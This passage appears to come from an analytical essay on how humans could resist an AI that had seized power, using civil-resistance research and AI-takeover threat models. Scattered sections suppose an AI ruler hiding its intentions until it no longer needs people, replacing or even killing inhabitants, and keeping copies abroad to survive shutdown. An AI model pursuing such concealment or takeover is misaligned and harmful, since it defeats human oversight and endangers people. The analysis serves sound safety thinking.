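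The last problem is that a war with an AI lacks obvious places to stop. Human enemies have often limited their wars by respecting borders, rivers or the difference between soldiers and civilians, partly because each side could answer a violation in kind. An AI might have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return. Goldstein suggests creating similarities between the two sides, for example by giving AIs a territory of their own. He also proposes giving them property rights, to encourage trade, and a role in democratic government.

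People would have to offer most of these things before an AI took control, while they still had them to give. Afterwards, they would need a way to hold the ruler to its promises. MacAskill thinks countries could one day agree to let an AGI enforce a treaty between them, once they could inspect its weights and confirm that it would do so. People and an AI ruler might do the same, but only if the people could check the enforcer themselves and the ruler could not alter it later.

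Goldstein limits his argument to AIs with roughly human levels of power, because a vastly stronger AI would have little reason to bargain. If an AI ruler had a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1 per cent of the resources at stake, it would offer the people at most about 2 per cent of them to avoid it. That share might still be enough for people to live well if the resources included everything an advanced AI could produce, but people would have no means of their own to make the ruler hand it over.

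## Whether an AI in control would need people to comply

A ruler that never tires of ruling can still fall if the people it depends on stop helping. Human rulers have always had this weakness, because they need people to guard prisons, collect taxes and run railways. An AI ruler might eventually need nobody. It would then be very hard to outlast even if it cared little about staying in control, because it would give up almost nothing by staying.

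### Why rulers have needed obedience

In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, the political scientist Gene Sharp (1990) argues that rulers have no power of their own and must get it from the society they govern. He lists six sources of it: authority, the number of people who cooperate, their skills, their habits of obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. Punishment doesn't free a ruler from needing cooperation, because the police and soldiers who carry it out can refuse too. If enough people keep refusing to cooperate despite the punishment, the regime loses its power.

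Sharp thought refusal works only when it is widespread and people can act together through unions, churches, villages or other bodies. Otherwise the ruler can deal with them one by one. Refusal also achieves more when the ruler badly needs what people are withholding.

Summy (1994), in *Nonviolence and the case of the extremely ruthless opponent*, treats this dependence as the crucial condition. Summy thinks nonviolent resistance can succeed against even the cruellest ruler, though critics often say otherwise, but that it is doomed if the ruler neither needs the resisters nor sees them as fellow humans, unless a third party can make up for this. An AI ruler could neither need people nor see them as fellow humans, without being cruel.

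### Evidence from campaigns of refusal

Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. The gap was smaller in campaigns over territory, which include those against occupation. *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, the opening chapter of their later book, reports only a slight advantage for nonviolent campaigns in this group.

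Disobedience by soldiers and police seems to matter a great deal. When large parts of the security forces stopped following orders, a nonviolent campaign's odds of succeeding rather than failing were about 46 times higher. By that estimate, a campaign with a one-in-five chance of success would have better than a nine-in-ten chance once the soldiers defected. The true effect is probably smaller, since the estimate comes from only 94 campaigns and soldiers may desert because a regime is already collapsing. Stephan and Chenoweth say they can't establish causation because their data don't capture the order of events. About half of the successful nonviolent campaigns succeeded without such defections, sometimes because civil servants changed sides instead.

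Refusal has worked less often in recent years. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) reports that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from 65 per cent in the 1990s to less than 34 per cent after 2010, while the rate for violent campaigns fell to 8 per cent. Governments have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence. But Chenoweth puts more blame on the movements, which have become smaller and rely too much on marches and too little on strikes. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s and 1.3 per cent after 2010. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab says that about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010.

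Even the older advantage of nonviolent campaigns is disputed. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed the data behind Chenoweth and Stephan's book. They found that the book had misreported some results and that others changed under modest, reasonable changes to the statistical models. They conclude that the data give no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are much more effective than violent ones. This weakens the case for choosing peaceful methods over armed ones, but it doesn't affect Sharp's more basic claim that human rulers need human help.

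East Timor shows how people can use a ruler's dependence on somebody else. Indonesia invaded in 1975, and by 1980 its army had destroyed most of the armed resistance and nearly a third of the population had died. From 1988 a movement led largely by students turned to peaceful protest, often when foreign dignitaries were visiting. In November 1991 Indonesian troops shot dead more than 200 people in a funeral procession in Dili, the capital, and a British cameraman filmed it. The next year the United States Congress cut off funds for training Indonesian officers. After an economic crisis and mass protests brought down Indonesia's President Suharto in 1998, his successor allowed a referendum, and almost 80 per cent of voters chose independence.

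Indonesia needed little from the East Timorese, so a strike in Dili would probably have achieved nothing. But Indonesia needed foreign aid and goodwill, and the protesters could reach the countries that provided both. An AI ruler that still had to buy something important from abroad would have a similar weakness.

### Replacing the people who could refuse

Rulers often try to replace helpers they can't trust. In May 1989 crowds in Beijing blocked the first troops sent to clear them, and a general refused to lead his men against them. The government brought in other units, which killed hundreds of people, possibly more, on the night of 3 June. But those units were also made up of people who might have refused.

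Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could free rulers from depending on people's cooperation. It focuses on a small group of people seizing power with AI systems loyal only to them. Robots and drones could replace soldiers, and software could replace officials. The new rulers could also replace striking workers and, eventually, the supporters who helped them take power. The argument applies at least as well to an AI that ruled on its own behalf.

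Armies would be cautious about handing weapons to machines, but Forethought expects competition with rival powers to push them into it, especially during a crisis. A ruler wouldn't have to automate the whole army to take power, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could stop other forces from intervening. Keeping control of a hostile country for decades would take many more battalions.

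An AI army might still disobey. Developers could train its systems to refuse illegal orders, as Forethought recommends. Forethought also recommends buying military AI from several independent suppliers. But people would have much less influence over whether machines disobey. Police officers facing a crowd may know that their relatives are in it, and they have to live in the same country afterwards. A drone has no relatives in the crowd, so protesters would depend on its training having given it some other reason to disobey.

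Sharp's theory does not guarantee that an AI ruler would need people to comply. In an earlier book, which the Albert Einstein Institution publishes online, Sharp writes that a ruler with unlimited access to the sources of power would have unlimited power. He thought this could rarely if ever happen because people supplied those sources. If machines could supply labour, skill and punishment, an AI could rule without people accepting its authority.

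People could also lose their leverage without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a world in which companies replace workers because AI is cheaper, and people stop learning skills they expect machines to take over. At first people might live well on welfare payments or income from shares while their part in running the economy shrank. By the time they wanted to strike, they might have no jobs. In a worse version, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy until many people couldn't afford necessities.

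The same could happen to culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that produce and consume culture would weaken this check. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares one possible future to the present situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is flourishing while they remain marginal in the countries around them. The Baltic peoples' songs and memories kept their claim to independence alive, but the songs would have helped much less if Moscow had never weakened.

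*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. This assumption matters for resistance because, if automation stalled while machines still needed human technicians, those technicians could keep considerable power over any ruler.

### When control costs almost nothing

Lowering the occupier's cost of control would change the result of the v/c model more than almost any plausible change in resolve. Suppose machines cut that cost in the basic example from 20 to 1 per year.

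| Side | Value of winning (v) | Cost per year (c) | Years it lasts (v/c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The occupied | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Human occupier | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| AI ruler with the same resolve | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| AI ruler facing ten times the cost | 100 | 10 | 10 |

The AI ruler lasts 100 years instead of five, although it cares no more about winning than the human occupier did. The occupied still care ten times as much as the ruler, but they give up after 10 years. To match its endurance, they would have to raise the ruler's yearly losses tenfold or cut their own from 100 to 10. Cutting their own might be easier, because a people that stopped fighting but kept its language and claim to independence, as the Baltic peoples did, would lose much less each year.

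The effect is smaller for a ruler that ignores past losses and considers only whether control is still worth more than the alternative. In the earlier example of such a ruler, resistance had to add more than 30 to the yearly cost of control to make it leave. If control cost 1 instead of 20, resistance would have to add more than 49, which is about 1.6 times as much, not twenty times.

A ruler may also leave even when control is easy to maintain. The United States left Afghanistan after years of low American casualties because its leaders saw little value in remaining. An AI might also leave if it saw more value in doing something else, but the people under its control would have done little to cause its departure and might have no way to hasten it.

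### Why refusal and guerrilla war might fail

A ruler that needed no human labour would have only seizure aims, which it could achieve by force alone. It could take and hold the mines, farmland and power stations, and run them with machines. If France had had such machines in the Ruhr in 1923, it could have ignored the miners' refusal to dig coal.

Such a ruler might still want people to stop doing certain things, like building a rival AI, but it could prevent that without their compliance by confiscating the computer chips they would need. Refusal would give people leverage only if the ruler wanted something it couldn't take by force. For example, an AI whose goals included earning people's trust couldn't achieve that goal if they withheld it.

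Guerrillas would face different problems. A ruler with cheap machines could guard far more of the country than a human army could, and no voters would object when it lost machines. Guerrillas hide among civilians, which protects them only if the enemy can't find them or won't attack the civilians. An AI that could follow everyone's movements might pick out individual guerrillas, much as Chechen soldiers could identify insurgents whom Russian soldiers missed.

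If an AI ruler couldn't find the people resisting it, it might attack everyone. Human armies have often done this, but even brutal ones usually had some reason to hold back. They needed workers and taxpayers, feared foreign reactions, or had soldiers who would talk about what they had seen. A ruler that needed nobody would lack most of these reasons. France in Algeria and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan were brutal and still lost, but both could go home when they had had enough, while an AI ruler might have no other home or no reason to prefer one.

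Resisting by making control burdensome is dangerous when the ruler doesn't need people to comply. An occupier will usually consider leaving a territory that has become too much of a burden. A ruler that wants the land but has no use for the inhabitants could instead deport or kill them, if that took fewer resources than continuing to guard them. People under such a ruler might be safer making themselves easy to leave alone, which is the opposite of the strategy implied by Mack's theory.

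All of this assumes that the AI has no restraint of its own. An AI could need nothing from people and still refuse to harm them because it had learned in training that harming people was wrong. That would give people some room to resist, but they would be relying on the AI's values and might not find out how firm those were until they tested them.

### The work that machines would have to take over

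An AI ruler would need to replace people in a very wide range of jobs, some much easier to automate than others. AI has advanced most in computer work, such as the game-building that Bai and colleagues tested. Once an AI system can do such a job, its owner can run many copies of it. Forethought estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, companies could afford to run millions or even billions of copies by 2030.

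Physical work can't spread as quickly, because a factory has to build each robot from metal, motors and batteries. Forethought cites a rough 2025 estimate that a humanoid robot costs about 18 dollars an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below one dollar. That drop would be close to the cut from 20 to 1 in the v/c example, although robots would be only part of the cost of control. Forethought also says that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every task.

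The war in Ukraine shows how useful machines can be in battle and how much they still depend on people. By 2025 drones were causing most of the casualties. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only drones and ground robots. But people steered the machines from a distance, and others built, repaired and supplied them. Infantry still had to hold the ground. An occupying army also has to search houses, guard prisoners and mend its own vehicles, and these tasks may be harder for a robot than attacking a trench.

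The machines that run AI depend on people as well. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced chips. It relies on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, from a single Dutch company, ASML. Each of the most advanced machines has more than 100,000 parts, which hundreds of specialist firms in several countries help supply. Data centres also need electricity, cooling and repairs. In 2024 Meta trained a large language model on about 16,000 chips, and faults and other problems interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Software handled nearly all of the restarts, but it could not physically replace broken parts.

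An AI that took control before robots could keep it running would need thousands of people to do that work, and many more to feed and supply them. Those people could refuse, as soldiers and railway workers have refused human rulers. The AI could threaten or bribe them, but it would still depend on their compliance and would have to judge, as earlier rulers did, how much they were prepared to suffer.

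Partial automation could make the remaining workers more powerful for a time. If machines do everything in a power station except one essential repair, the few people who can do that repair can shut the station down by refusing. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified economic model in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. Workers' power over an AI ruler might rise and fall in a similar way. But a small group is easier to watch, pay well or hold hostage, so even essential workers may not be able to refuse safely.

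The timing of a takeover therefore matters more than what robots can do today. An AI ruler that understood its dependence on people would have good reason to hide its intentions until it no longer needed them, or to use its first years in power to replace them. People would have the most leverage early on, when they might not yet see any reason to use it.

### Defeating a ruler that still wants to rule

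If an AI's will can't fade, people might still defeat it by destroying its capacity, which was also Rhodesia's weak point. The insurgents Mack studied could not reach the factories in the occupier's home country, but people living under an AI ruler might be close to its power lines and data centres.

Cutting off new chips would work slowly. Let f be the share of the ruler's chips that fail each year. If it can't replace any, the share still working after t years is

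(1 − f)ᵗ.

If f is 10 per cent, half the chips will have failed in a little under seven years, and a ruler that started with ten times as many chips as it needed could keep going for almost 22 years. The occupied in the v/c example last only ten years, and about 35 per cent of the chips would still be working then. They could win in this way only if the ruler needed more than 35 per cent of its original chips to stay in control.

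Cutting off electricity would work much faster. Many data centres keep only a few days' fuel for their generators, and replacing a large transformer can take years. But hospitals, water pumps and food stores rely on the same grid. An AI that had prepared for an attack, with its own power plants and spare parts, might be harmed less by a long blackout than the people who caused it. It could also keep copies of itself in other countries, so destroying every data centre in one country might free that country for a while without defeating the AI.

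These limits make early preparation important for both sides. If people kept control of chip factories, or of enough power stations to shut the data centres down, an AI would use up its reserves faster than it could replace them. Once it could build its own chips and robots, it might replace its losses indefinitely. People would then have to destroy its equipment faster than it could rebuild, which would be much closer to conventional war than to a contest of endurance.

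### Rival powers and rival AIs as sponsors

Foreign help has often made up for what resisters lacked. Stephan and Chenoweth found that open support from another state nearly tripled a violent campaign's chances of succeeding rather than failing, though the statistical evidence is fairly weak. Such support made no clear difference to nonviolent campaigns, perhaps because people who expect foreigners to help do less themselves.

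An AI that ruled only part of the world might face sponsors of this kind. A neighbouring country that feared it would be next could offer people under AI rule refuge, weapons and computing power. It could also refuse to sell the ruler chips or spare parts, which would give those people the kind of indirect leverage that East Timor had over Indonesia. If the AI ruled everywhere, no outside country could do either.

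Another AI could also sponsor a resistance. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union armed each other's enemies because this was cheaper than fighting directly. A rival AI might help people for the same reason, and in a way no human sponsor could. Forethought warns that military AI systems may be open to hacking, and that an attacker with far better cyber abilities could disable or take over many of them at once. A rival with those abilities could turn part of the ruler's army against it, which would help the resistance as mutinies have in the past.

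But the rival would need a reason to involve people. The superpowers armed Afghans and Vietnamese because they could fight where the superpowers didn't want to risk their own soldiers. A rival AI with cheap robots might have no such reason. People could still be useful if they worked inside the ruler's facilities, knew where its equipment was, or could move around without attracting attention. But the more completely the ruler had replaced people, the less access they would have and the less they could offer the rival.

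Sponsors also pursue their own interests, as South Africa did when it pushed Rhodesia to settle. Two AIs that could inspect each other's systems might reach a deal more easily than human rivals could, and one could agree to stop supporting the resistance in return for concessions. Even if the rival AI helped people remove the ruler, it might need their obedience as little as the old ruler did.
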